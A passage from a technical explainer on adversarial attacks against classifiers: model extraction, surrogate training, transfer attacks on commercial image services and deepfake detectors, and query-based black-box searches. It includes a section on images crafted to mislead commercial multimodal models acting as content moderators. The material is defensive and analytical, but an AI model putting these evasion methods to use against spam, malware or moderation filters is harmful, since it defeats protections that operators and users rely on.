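The attacker now has g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1 exactly and can do all further work offline. Copying a linear filter with n features this way takes n + 1 queries, so copying one as large as Lowd and Meek's would take almost 290,000. The queries would look odd to an operator who checked, since each contains only one feature.

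If the service returns a probability p computed like Chrome's score, the attacker can still recover the sum as ln(p / (1 − p)). For the query (0, 0, 0), the toy filter would return 0.2689, from which the attacker would get −1. Even if the service rounded the probability to 0.27, the attacker would get −0.995, close enough for most purposes.

With label access, the attacker can still find the boundary by trial. If x₂ and x₃ are 0, the toy filter's label changes when x₁ passes 0.5. If x₁ and x₂ are 0, it changes when x₃ passes 1, and if x₁ is 1 and x₃ is 0, it changes when x₂ passes 1. Halving an interval ten times locates each point to within about 0.002, so about thirty queries fix the boundary almost exactly. The attacker can't tell whether the weights are (2, −1, 1) with offset −1 or (4, −2, 2) with offset −2, since both give the same label to any given input, but doesn't need to know this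 just to evade the filter.

### Scores in email headers

Operators sometimes reveal scores accidentally. Proofpoint's email filter put details of its spam scoring in message headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, anyone who collected these scores could build a "copy-cat" model and use it to learn how to write emails that score better.

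The scores could reach an outsider through bounce messages. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that if a customer had not set the filter to check that recipients exist, a message to an invalid address could reach a downstream mail server, which would return it with the scoring header included. An attacker therefore needed neither an account with Proofpoint nor a mailbox behind the filter. The target might have noticed a large number of messages to nonexistent addresses, but spam filters receive many such messages anyway.

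Proofpoint disputed how useful the copy was. It said the copied score was an intermediate value that the product did not use directly to block spam. It also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also used a newer engine that adjusts its scoring for each recipient in real time. It rated the vulnerability low in severity, at 3.7 out of 10. It advised customers to turn on the recipient check and told them they could remove the header without making the filter less effective.

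These are reasonable objections to a claim that the copy defeats the whole product. Neither document reports how many crafted emails got through. But the case shows that attackers can get scores from a filter that is supposed to give senders almost no information, and that those scores can leak through a customer's settings rather than the model itself.

### Training a substitute on labels

Most targets are neither linear nor so generous with scores. Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to train a surrogate, which they call a substitute, using only the target's labels. The attacker doesn't know the target's design and wants to limit the number of queries, so the method uses the current substitute to choose the next ones:

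1. The attacker collects a small set of inputs of the right kind, and picks a network design that suits the task.
2. The attacker sends the inputs to the target and records its labels.
3. The attacker trains the substitute on these inputs and labels.
4. For each input, the attacker computes how the substitute's output changes with every feature, and makes a new input by taking a step along the result.
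5. The attacker adds the new inputs to the set and returns to step 2, sending the target only the new ones.

The new input in step 4 is

x′ = x + λ · sign(J(x)[y])

where y is the label that the target gave to x. J is the substitute's Jacobian, a table with one gradient for each category, and J(x)[y] is the gradient for category y. The size of λ sets the length of the step. If λ is positive, the substitute becomes more confident in y, and if λ is negative, the input moves towards the substitute's boundary.

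Suppose an early substitute for the toy filter has weights (1, −1, 3) and offset −1. It correctly labels (1, 1, 1) as "bad". For that label, the signs are (+1, −1, +1), so a step with λ = −0.3 gives (0.7, 1.3, 0.7). The substitute scores this input 0.5 and labels it "bad", but the target scores it −0.2 and labels it "fine". This disagreement shows where the substitute's boundary is wrong, and the next round of training will move it. A random message far from the boundary would probably have received the same label from both models, so training on it would have changed the substitute little.

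Each round doubles the set, so n starting inputs need n · 2ʳ queries after r rounds. With 100 inputs, six rounds take 6,400 queries. A follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), slows this growth by adding only a random sample of k new inputs per round after the first s rounds, which requires n · 2ˢ + k(r − s) queries. If the attacker stops doubling after three rounds and then adds 400 inputs per round, six rounds take 800 + 1,200 = 2,000 queries.

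The method needs gradients only from the substitute. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that it therefore also works against decision trees and other models without usable gradients, provided the substitute is flexible enough to imitate them. Papernot and colleagues also used it against commercial services, and *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) observes that many researchers have since used it to test defences.

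An operator would see hundreds or thousands of queries, many of them slightly altered versions of earlier ones, and could act on them before the attack begins.

### Copying accuracy and copying the boundary

A copy can be as accurate as the target and still be useless for evasion. Suppose that almost all spam reaching the toy filter has the features (1, 0, 1) and almost all legitimate mail has (0, 1, 0). The filter scores these 2 and −2. A copy that uses only x₁, with the score x₁ − 0.5, gives this mail the same labels. If an attacker lowers x₁ from 1 to 0.4 in a spam message, the copy's score drops to −0.1, so the message should pass. But the real filter gives (0.4, 0, 1) a score of 0.8 and flags it.

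This copy matches the filter on the mail that people send, but its boundary differs from the filter's. Adversarial examples are unlike ordinary inputs, so agreement on ordinary inputs is weak evidence of agreement on adversarial ones. For this reason, *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) stresses that Papernot chose queries to approximate the target's boundary, not to maximize the substitute's accuracy.

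A local copy can mislead an attacker, as it did in the PDFrate experiment. Šrndić and Laskov trained a support vector machine on other data as a copy of PDFrate. It was 99.5% accurate on that kind of data, but only 61% accurate on PDFrate's training files. It labelled more than a quarter of the unaltered malicious test files harmless, although PDFrate recognised them all as malicious. The gradient attack pushed every file far into the copy's harmless region, but the same files still had a median score of 34% on PDFrate.

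A random forest trained on other data gave the mimicry files a median score of 18%, while PDFrate gave them 37%, so an attacker who trusted that copy would have been far too confident despite using the right algorithm. When the copy was trained on PDFrate's own data, its median was 29% and PDFrate's was 28%, even though the copy used only two thirds of the features. The training data made the attack stronger and let the attacker predict offline how well it would do.

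### How hard copying is now

Some researchers try to recover a neural network almost exactly from its outputs, using methods from code-breaking. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) traces the problem back to 1991. The goal is a functionally equivalent network, which gives the same output as the original for every input. The paper explains that the attacker can't find the original weights in their original order, because rearranging the units within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output.

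*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) aims for a close version of this goal using only the target's labels. The copy's raw output may differ from the target's by at most a small ε. It makes the strong assumptions that the attacker knows the network's full design and can send any list of numbers as input, that the network computes with high precision, and that every unit is a ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) also assumes a known design, but it measures how often the copy's labels agree with the target's on a stated distribution of inputs, separately from how accurately the weights are recovered. Separating the two is sensible, but an attacker planning evasion would also want to know how often the labels agree near the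 decision boundary, because a high average can hide poor agreement there.

Researchers are now relaxing the assumption that the attacker knows the network's design, as *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) does for image networks. The effort needed to extract a network from labels is less settled. Ito, Miura and Todo, whom the 2026 paper cites, ask in their title whether such extraction is "really polynomial", meaning that the effort grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

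Some of the remaining assumptions don't hold for security products. An attacker can send a malware detector only files, not arbitrary lists of numbers, and the features of a file depend on one another. When Šrndić and Laskov tried to set the length of a PDF's author field to 0, the length came out as 11 because they had also set the numbers of letters and digits in the field. Near-exact extraction therefore seems a more immediate threat to services that accept raw numerical inputs than to malware detectors.

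Approximate copying has no such requirements and is possible even without suitable data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes "data-free" extraction, in which the attacker knows nothing about the training data and generates artificial queries, using the target's answers to improve each new batch. This may make the attack easier to detect, since an operator who looks at the queries could notice that they don't resemble a customer's ordinary files.

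## Whether an attack that works on the copy works on the live system

The Azure team could expect the target to misclassify the same inputs as the stolen copy, because the two were the same model. An attacker with only a surrogate depends on transfer, in which an adversarial example made on one model also fools another. Published transfer rates range from near zero to over 90%, depending on the two models, the attack and the perturbation budget. A live system also differs from a copy of the model in ways that lie outside the model itself.

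### A surrogate with one wrong sign

Suppose an attacker's surrogate for the toy filter has weights (2, 1, 1) and offset −3. It gives the input (1, 1, 1) the correct score of 1, but the filter's second weight is actually −1. The attacker therefore lowers all three features, but should have raised x₂.

Lowering each feature by 0.25 brings the surrogate's score to 0, so the attack appears to work. But the target's score falls by only 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 per unit of change, instead of 4, so the input (0.75, 0.75, 0.75) still scores 0.5 and the filter flags it. The attacker has to lower each feature by 0.5, twice the change needed by someone who knows the true weights.

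Some errors in the surrogate weaken an attack more than others. If the surrogate had the wrong sign on the first weight instead, with weights (−2, −1, 1), the attacker would raise x₁ and x₂ and lower x₃. Per unit of change, these would shift the target's score by +2, −1 and −1, which sum to zero, so no budget would be large enough.

The attacker cannot tell from the surrogate that a change of 0.25 will be too small. An attacker who relies on transfer therefore does better to use the whole budget than to stop at the surrogate's boundary. With a budget of 0.5, the attack on the toy filter succeeds despite the wrong sign.

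### Why some surrogates work better than others

The same reasoning applies to models that aren't linear, as long as the change is small or the model's loss curves only slightly. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, considered an attacker who moves an input a Euclidean distance ε along the surrogate's gradient. The target's loss then rises by about

ΔL ≈ ε · ‖∇L‖ · cos θ

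where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the gradients point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the attack is as good as a white-box one. If they are perpendicular, cos θ is 0 and the attack achieves nothing.

For the surrogate with the wrong second weight, cos θ is (4 − 1 + 1)/6, or about 0.67. An attacker who follows this surrogate therefore needs a Euclidean change of 0.61 to evade the toy filter, up from 0.41. This loss of efficiency is smaller than under the max norm, where the attacker uses only the signs of the weights and getting one of the three signs wrong halves the effect.

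The length of the target's gradient measures the target's own vulnerability, which the attacker can't change by choosing a better surrogate. Regularization, a training penalty that keeps a model simple, tends to shorten the gradient. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient lengths between models trained by different algorithms. The toy filter illustrates one reason, since doubling its weights and offset would double its gradient without changing any label.

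A complex surrogate may also have a very irregular loss, which the formula does not account for. An attack on such a model can exploit quirks that would disappear if the attacker retrained the model on different data. Demontis and colleagues measure this as the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given input across different training sets.

They tested the theory on images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on a different 5,900, without querying the target. For each learning algorithm, they compared a simple and a complex version. The simple versions were harder to attack and, on average, made better surrogates, although attacks crafted on them needed larger changes to the images. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well. The closer the two models' gradients were in direction, the closer the transfer attack came to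 being as effective as a white-box attack.

Tests on Android malware, in which the attacker could only add features to an app, mostly agreed with those on images. The exception was the random forest, which was easy to fool with images but much harder to fool with malware. In one tree, the choice between labeling a digit image 8 or 9 depended on whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack on an image changes nearly every pixel, so it is likely to change the result of such a rule somewhere in most trees. The malware attack changed at most 30 features, which left many trees unaffected.

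An attacker can't calculate cos θ without the target's gradient, so the theory is better at explaining why an attack transferred than at predicting whether the next one will. The theory implies that an attacker should use a simple, strongly regularized surrogate, but later tests on commercial services only partly supported this.

### Early tests on commercial services

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier on them and returned only labels. The classifier was 94.97% accurate. They trained a substitute on its answers, starting from 150 other digits, and the service misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made using the substitute. When they started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute was only 67% accurate, but the service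 still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples. In similar attacks, a model hosted by Amazon misclassified 96.19% and one hosted by Google misclassified 88.94%.

These results showed that an attacker could fool a remote model without knowing its design or training data. They are weaker evidence about products in use, because Papernot and colleagues attacked models they had created on their own accounts. The changes to the images were also large. The best MetaMind result allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the researchers' own digit classifier, about 22% of the adversarial examples transferred when the limit was 0.25, compared with 85% when it was 0.5.

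In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked commercial image-recognition models from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They tried 180 combinations of surrogate and attack, each on the same 200 photographs. Averaged over the combinations, the misclassification rates for objects were 23.2% for Google, 19.3% for Baidu, 7.1% for Amazon and 6.4% for Alibaba. They treat these averages as what an inexperienced attacker could expect from picking a combination at random.

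Success was hard to define because each service returns several labels from its own vocabulary, each with a confidence score. Amazon's service labelled one picture of a baseball "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%, and none of these is clearly wrong. The researchers listed the acceptable labels for each kind of object by hand. They counted an attack as successful if none of these labels scored above 50% at Google or Amazon, or above 10% at Alibaba or Baidu, whose models generally give lower scores. They warn against using the results to rank the companies. Their success rate also includes any photograph that a service would have mislabelled without an attack.

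Mao and colleagues compared their results with six conclusions from laboratory research. Three failed, two held in part, and one held fully: simple attacks transfer better than elaborate ones. The one-step gradient attack beat its repeated version by about 7 percentage points, even though the repeated version is much stronger on the surrogate.

The advice to use simple surrogates was one of the failures. Among surrogates of one design, a 16-layer network did about 8 points better than shallower or deeper ones. This doesn't quite contradict Demontis and colleagues, who defined complexity by how much the surrogate's loss varies. Mao and colleagues counted layers and parameters instead, because measuring that variation would have taken too much computation.

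They also found that "similarity" between a surrogate and a target is hard to define. A surrogate pretrained on a large public image collection was about 5% more accurate, and so presumably more like the commercial models. For object recognition, attacks built on it were slightly less likely to cause a mistake of any kind, but slightly more likely to cause the same mistake the surrogate had made. If similarity were a single quantity, both rates should have moved in the same direction.

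### Sixty detectors attacked from one another

Recent experiments show the same gap between success on the surrogate and success on other models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of published transfer attacks under uniform conditions, with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 16/255 (the max-norm budget). The repeated gradient attack fooled its surrogate on 99.6% of images, another network of the same broad type on 36.5%, and a vision transformer, which has a very different design, on only 7.5%. The one-step attack fooled the surrogate on only 49.2% but transferred better, fooling the other two on 54.6% and 11.9%.

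The repeated attack apparently overfits, adapting the image to details that only the surrogate has. One remedy is momentum, which adds up the gradients from earlier steps so that the search doesn't follow every local bend in the loss. Another is variance tuning, which also uses the gradients at nearby inputs. Using both raised the rates on the other two networks to 70.8% and 31.9%. Wang and colleagues also found that some published methods did no better than established ones under equal test conditions, so a transfer rate reported in the paper that introduces an attack deserves some suspicion.

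In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) studied the choice of surrogate more systematically. They trained 60 detectors of AI-manipulated face images, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (earlier training on a different task) and five sets of training images. They used each detector as a surrogate against every other, giving 3,540 surrogate-target pairs for each attack. The attacker altered 2,000 fake images by up to 8/255 to make them pass as real. They counted a success only if the target had recognised the unaltered image as fake.

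The two attacks were AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong attacks, and CW-EOT, which finds changes that survive small rotations, shifts, rescaling and noise. CW-EOT does this using expectation over transformation, the technique that MITRE's team applied to its printed pattern. Both attacks succeeded on over 99.7% of images against the surrogate itself. Against other detectors, the average success rate was 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT.

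Attacks transferred much better between detectors that shared a characteristic. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when two detectors shared one characteristic, with the others held fixed.

| What the two detectors shared | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type of network only | 3.7 | 7.1 |

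The best surrogate therefore depends on the attack. It is more useful to match the target's design for AutoAttack and its training data for CW-EOT. The effect of pretraining matters in practice because companies often start from public models, and a surrogate built from the same model already shares part of the target's training.

### How an average hides a weak pair

Very different situations can produce an average as low as 7%, and in some of them an attacker will usually succeed. Suppose that an operator tests a classifier with attacks built on ten surrogates. If the attacks from one surrogate succeed on 90% of images and those from each of the others on 1%, the average is 9.9%, but an attacker who has the one good surrogate will still succeed nine times out of ten. If the attacks from each surrogate instead succeed on a different tenth of the images, the average is 10%, but an attacker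 who can try all ten versions of an image will always succeed.

Mamede and colleagues counted an image as a success if any version of it, made with either attack on any permitted surrogate, fooled the target. When they permitted every detector except the target as a surrogate, the mean success rate was 96.37%. When they excluded surrogates that had the target's network design or whose training data contained the target's full set of fake images, the rate was still 64.48%, and CW-EOT alone achieved 62.59%.

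These figures are upper bounds, because they assume the attacker knows which version of each image will work. Under the stricter rule, most targets had 30 permitted surrogates, and using two attacks on each surrogate gives 60 versions of each image. Detectors trained on all kinds of fakes had 40 surrogates, which gives 80 versions. An attacker who can't tell in advance which version will pass has to submit them one after another, which turns the offline attack into a small online search.

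The detectors were also fairly weak. Most did well on the kind of fake they were trained to recognise but poorly on a mixture of kinds. Mamede and colleagues trained each configuration only once and caution that the results may not extend to defended detectors. A well-made commercial product might resist attacks better, but a low average success rate across surrogates would not be good evidence that it does.

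### Ten commercial models

Public surrogates can also work well against heavily developed commercial systems. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked ten commercial multimodal models, which answer questions about images in ordinary language. These included versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They tried to make each model describe a picture chosen by the attacker instead of the one it received. The success rate averaged 77.1% and ranged from 62.3% to 85.7%.

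The surrogates were three public versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. For each image, the attack repeats three steps 300 times:

1. It randomly crops and resizes the image, and randomly switches off parts of the surrogates, so that the result can't depend on exact details.
2. It measures how closely the image matches the attacker's chosen picture and captions, using several of the surrogates' later layers as well as their final output.
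3. It changes the pixels to improve the average match, with a penalty if the surrogates disagree.

This takes about four minutes per image on one consumer graphics card and needs no queries to the target. An older attack that used only the final layer of the same surrogates averaged 36.2%, which means much of the improvement came from the method rather than from better surrogates.

The 77.1% success rate is not directly comparable with the rates for the deepfake detectors. The perturbation budget was twice as large, at 16/255. On six of the models, halving it reduced the average success rate from 81.4% to 47.7%. The definition of success was also looser than requiring a changed label. An AI judge compared the target's caption for the altered image with its caption for the chosen picture, and any similarity score above 0.5 counted as a success.

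Nie and colleagues also ran a test closer to ordinary evasion, in which they asked two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whether images contained unsafe content such as violence. The attack reduced the share of unsafe images that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%. These results show that a company would be unwise to rely on such a model alone for moderation. But the models were acting as moderators only because the researchers had asked them to, so the test doesn't show how a company's full moderation system, with other filters and human reviewers, would have performed.

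More reasoning time didn't consistently protect models from the attack. In the caption test, the attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 64% of cases when the model answered directly and in 70% when it reasoned at length. This may be because the attack corrupts the information the model extracts from the image, so the reasoning starts from a false description.

Nie and colleagues suggest that CLIP and the targets represent images in similar ways. They found such similarities between CLIP and two open models but couldn't inspect the commercial ones. If they are right, a surrogate doesn't have to closely resemble a particular product, because models that learn to connect images with language may share many weaknesses.

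### What the copy leaves out

A surrogate usually imitates only the model, while the target includes the processing around it. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes an image classifier as a chain of sensor, preprocessing and model. It argues that a realistic attacker controls only the input to the preprocessing, so the search for an adversarial example must account for the preprocessing.

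**Rounding and compression** can erase small changes. Suppose the live toy filter rounds each feature to the nearest 0.2 before scoring it. The white-box attack's input (0.75, 1.25, 0.75) becomes (0.8, 1.2, 0.8), which scores 0.2, so the filter flags it. An attacker who knows about the rounding can change each feature by slightly more than 0.3, which the filter rounds up to a change of 0.4, and the score falls to −0.6. The rounding stops an attacker who is unaware of it, but an informed attacker needs only a slightly larger change and gains a safety margin from the rounding. JPEG compression also rounds, but it rounds the strengths of patterns within small blocks of pixels.

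Resizing can also remove an attack's changes. If a service halves an image by averaging neighbouring pixels, a change that raises one pixel and lowers its neighbour by the same amount cancels out, while a change that raises both survives. Some resizing methods skip pixels, so changing a skipped pixel has no effect.

An attacker who doesn't know what preprocessing the target uses can look for changes to the input that survive many kinds. Mamede and colleagues report that Neekhara and colleagues made adversarial examples that still worked after shifting, resizing and added noise, and that these examples transferred between deepfake detectors with different preprocessing. The random cropping in Nie and colleagues' attack probably helps in the same way. With 10 random crops at each step instead of 3, the attack's average success rate on six commercial models rose from 71.7% to 81.4%.

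The live system may use a different **threshold** from the copy, even if the model is the same. An attacker who believes that the toy filter flags scores above 0 may submit (0.7, 1.3, 0.7), which scores −0.2. If the operator has lowered the threshold to −0.3 to catch more spam, the filter flags it. When a cloud service returns scores, each customer chooses a threshold. An adversarial image that lowers the correct label's confidence from 90% to 30% works against a customer who requires 50% confidence, but not against one who acts on anything above 10%.

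**Additional rules** can catch an input that the model misses. The white-box attack on the toy filter raises x₂ to 1.25. If the operator also flags any message with x₂ above 1.2, because so many "good" words look suspicious, that attack fails. The attack from the surrogate with the wrong sign would pass, because it lowers x₂ to 0.5. A rule that blocks the most efficient attack may therefore miss a less efficient one. The products in the earlier cases also had extra checks, including Cylance's second model and Kaspersky's human analysts.

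**Updates** to the live system can make a finished attack fail, as with the outdated copy of the toy filter. Mao and colleagues note that Amazon says its image service keeps learning from new data. An attack that transfers widely is less likely to fail after such changes. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, a single altered image misled six commercial models from different companies, and an update to one of those models would probably change it less than the six differ from each other.

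A test on a surrogate can therefore overestimate how well an attack will work on the live system, even when the surrogate's gradients match the target's well. The tests on commercial services include some of these differences, since the images passed through whatever preprocessing each company used, but they rarely include a customer's own thresholds and rules.

### The argument from secrecy

The low average rates suggest that an operator can protect a model by keeping it secret. The argument has two premises:

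1. To evade a classifier, an attacker needs its gradients, which a secret model doesn't reveal.
2. No surrogate that the attacker can get is a good enough substitute.

If both are true, an attacker without the model can't evade it. The argument also depends on the model staying secret. After the Azure exercise, an operator can't take that for granted, and no one can guarantee it for a model shipped to users.

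#### The need for gradients

An attacker can evade a classifier without gradients. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced a method that uses only the target's final decisions. It starts from a heavily altered input that the target already misclassifies, then gradually reduces the alteration while checking that the target still misclassifies it. The method requires queries to the target but no surrogate.

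Mao and colleagues tested an attack that comes close to needing neither gradients nor queries. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 0.1, and repeated this up to 1,000 times until the result fooled a surrogate. These images fooled Google's service 39.1% of the time, Baidu's 36.7%, Alibaba's 25.4% and Amazon's 16.5%. These rates are higher than those of many gradient attacks with the same max-norm limit.

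This is surprising, given how badly random noise did against the digit classifier that Szegedy and colleagues tested. Mao and colleagues attribute the result to the Euclidean size of the change, which they say predicts transfer much better than its max norm does. Changing every pixel by the full amount gives the largest Euclidean size the budget allows. The surrogate also filtered the results, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from noise alone. If most of it did, part of what researchers record as transfer may be ordinary sensitivity to poor images.

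The weaker claim that gradients make an attack more efficient is easier to defend. An attacker without them needs more queries or larger changes to the input, as Lowd and Meek's spammers did.

#### The supply of good surrogates

The evidence on surrogates is mixed, and an attack's success depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker who picks one surrogate blindly, uses a small budget and gets a single attempt will usually fail. The deepfake study's averages of 7.21% and 19.52% apply to this kind of attacker, and they support the argument.

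Keeping a model secret is a weak defence against an attacker with more options. Nie and colleagues searched for attacks on public surrogates, without querying the target during the search, and succeeded more than half the time against every commercial model they tried. An attacker who can query the target can also train a substitute on its outputs, as Papernot and colleagues did, or submit versions of an input made on many surrogates. Mamede and colleagues conclude from their stricter test that hiding the model and its training data "is not enough to defend against attackers that can probe the target model".

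How good a surrogate has to be also depends on how much a failed attempt harms the attacker. A 7% success rate is useless to someone who presents a single altered photograph at an identity check, but very useful to a spammer who sends a million messages. An attacker who tried twenty different images, each with an independent 7.21% chance of success, would have a 78% chance of getting at least one through. In practice, the chances aren't independent, because a badly matched surrogate tends to fail on nearly everything. The attacker would therefore do better to vary the surrogate as well as the image.

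#### What secrecy still buys

Keeping a classifier secret therefore makes attacks less reliable and often harder to carry out, but it doesn't make the classifier robust. In the deepfake study, attacks succeeded almost every time when the attacker had the model itself, but usually failed when the attacker had only a randomly chosen surrogate. An attacker can compensate by making a larger change to the input, which is easier to notice, or by using more surrogates, which takes more computing.

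An operator who announces which public model a product started from gives attackers a considerable advantage. Under CW-EOT, attacks built on one detector pretrained on face recognition fooled another with the same pretraining 33% of the time, compared with 6% to 12% when the pretraining differed. Hiding the starting model helps less if there are only a few popular ones, since an attacker can try them all.

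Secrecy also prevents the attacker from knowing offline whether an attack will work, as the misleading copies of PDFrate showed. An attacker who wants more certainty has to test on the live system, where the operator can record, limit or charge for the attempts. If the service accepts unlimited anonymous submissions and nobody examines them, testing takes little effort and carries little risk.

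## How attacks search using a live system's answers

An attacker who tests inputs on the live system can use its answers in place of the model's gradient, and so doesn't need a copy of the model. The number of queries depends mainly on how much information each answer gives. A score gives more than a label because it shows how far a change moved the input towards the decision boundary, not only which side of the boundary the input is on.

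### Systems that return scores

The most direct method measures the gradient one feature at a time. The attacker raises feature i by a small amount h, then lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two scores:

∂g/∂xᵢ ≈ [g(x + heᵢ) − g(x − heᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is 1 for feature i and 0 for every other feature. This estimate is a finite difference. For the toy filter at (1, 1, 1) with h = 0.1, the two scores for the first feature are 1.2 and 0.8, so the estimate is 0.4/0.2 = 2, which is the correct weight.

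Estimating a gradient with two queries per feature takes too many queries for images. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, attacked a network whose inputs measure 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 features. A single gradient would take 536,406 queries, and an attack of 100 steps more than 50 million.

Ilyas and colleagues instead changed all the features at once, in random directions:

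∇g(x) ≈ (1/2nσ) · Σ [g(x + σuᵢ) − g(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

Each of the n directions uᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per feature, and σ sets the size of the change. The faster the score rises along a direction, the more that direction contributes to the estimate.

On the toy filter, suppose the attacker tries the directions (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1). The score rises at a rate of 2 along the first and 4 along the second. The estimate is the average of (2, 2, 2) and (4, −4, 4), which is (3, −1, 3). Its sizes are wrong, but an attack within a max-norm budget uses only the signs, which are correct. This took four queries instead of six. Averaging over every direction made of 1s and −1s would give exactly (2, −1, 1).

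The reduction in queries is far larger for images. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate and tried to make the network give each of 1,000 photographs a randomly chosen wrong label. No pixel could change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries, or about 231 steps.

Surprisingly, such rough estimates are good enough. With k random directions and n features, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(k/n). For 25 directions and their opposites, that is about 0.01, so each step is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. But the perpendicular parts of successive steps are random and mostly cancel, while the small parts along the gradient add up. If the gradient stayed the same for all 231 steps, the combined estimate would have a cosine of about 0.15.

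Some services return a score only for the top label, so an attacker who starts from the original photograph can't see the score of the wrong label they want. Ilyas and colleagues instead started from a picture that really did have the wanted label, and alternated between moving it towards the original photograph and raising the wanted label's score. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of photographs, with a median of 49,624 queries.

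They also used this method on Google Cloud Vision, which returns scores for a varying number of top labels. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they produced a picture that looked like a group of skiers, but the service labelled it "Dog" with a score of 91%. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that this one example took about 20,000 queries.

**Random search** doesn't estimate a gradient. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) pick a random direction from a fixed set, add it to or subtract it from the image, and keep the change if the score improves for the attacker. Their program has fewer than 20 lines, and they also demonstrated the attack on Google Cloud Vision.

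*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes a small square of the image at a random position in each step. The attack always uses the whole budget, and the squares shrink on a fixed schedule (*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, 2022). It therefore makes coarse changes first and fine ones later.

A similar search works on the toy filter with a budget of 0.25. The attacker moves every feature by the full 0.25 and tries to improve the signs:

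| Signs of the changes | Score | Attacker's decision |
|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | 1.5 | Starting point |
| −, +, + | 0.5 | Keep the new sign |
| −, −, + | 1.0 | Restore the old sign |
| −, +, − | 0 | Keep the new sign, because the input passes |

Four queries lead to the same input that the white-box attack found. Every query in a random search also tests a candidate for the final attack, whereas the gradient estimator uses most of its queries only to estimate the gradient.

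When the attacker would accept any wrong label, Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier max-norm attack on large photographs. Andriushchenko and colleagues also report that it sometimes succeeded more often than white-box gradient attacks. Those attacks can fail when a model's gradients are flat or misleading, a problem Square Attack avoids because it searches randomly instead of using gradients.

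### Systems that return only labels

If the system returns only a label, most small changes to the input don't alter the output. The attacker therefore starts from an input that already evades the classifier and searches for the decision boundary between it and the original input.

Suppose the attacker wants to stay close to (1, 1, 1), which the toy filter flags, and knows that (0, 1, 0) passes. The input a fraction t of the way from the first to the second is (1 − t, 1, 1 − t), which scores 1 − 3t. The attacker doesn't see this score, but can test the midpoint, t = 0.5, and learn that it passes, so the boundary lies between 0 and 0.5. The next two tests give "bad" at t = 0.25 and "fine" at t = 0.375.

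This method, called bisection, halves the interval with each answer. Ten queries narrow it by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which places the boundary between t = 0.3330 and t = 0.3340 (the true value is 1/3). An image with a million pixels would also take ten queries, because the search runs along a single line.

Bisection alone doesn't find the smallest change. The boundary point (2/3, 1, 2/3) is 0.47 from the original in Euclidean distance, while the nearest boundary point is 0.41 away. To get closer to the original, the attacker has to move along the boundary.

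The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, does this by trial and error:

1. The attacker starts from an input that the target mislabels, such as an image of random noise. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker starts from a real picture with that label.
2. The attacker takes a small random step that keeps the distance to the original the same, and checks the label.
3. If the target still mislabels the input, the attacker takes a small step towards the original and checks again.
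4. The attacker keeps the new input if it still works and otherwise goes back to the previous one.
5. The attacker adjusts the step sizes. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the passing side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long.

The search ends when the steps towards the original have shrunk to almost nothing. Brendel and colleagues found that the final changes were about as small as those from the best gradient attacks. On one image network, though, the search took an average of about 1.2 million queries per image over 20 images. DeepFool, a gradient attack, needed 7 evaluations of the network and 37 gradients.

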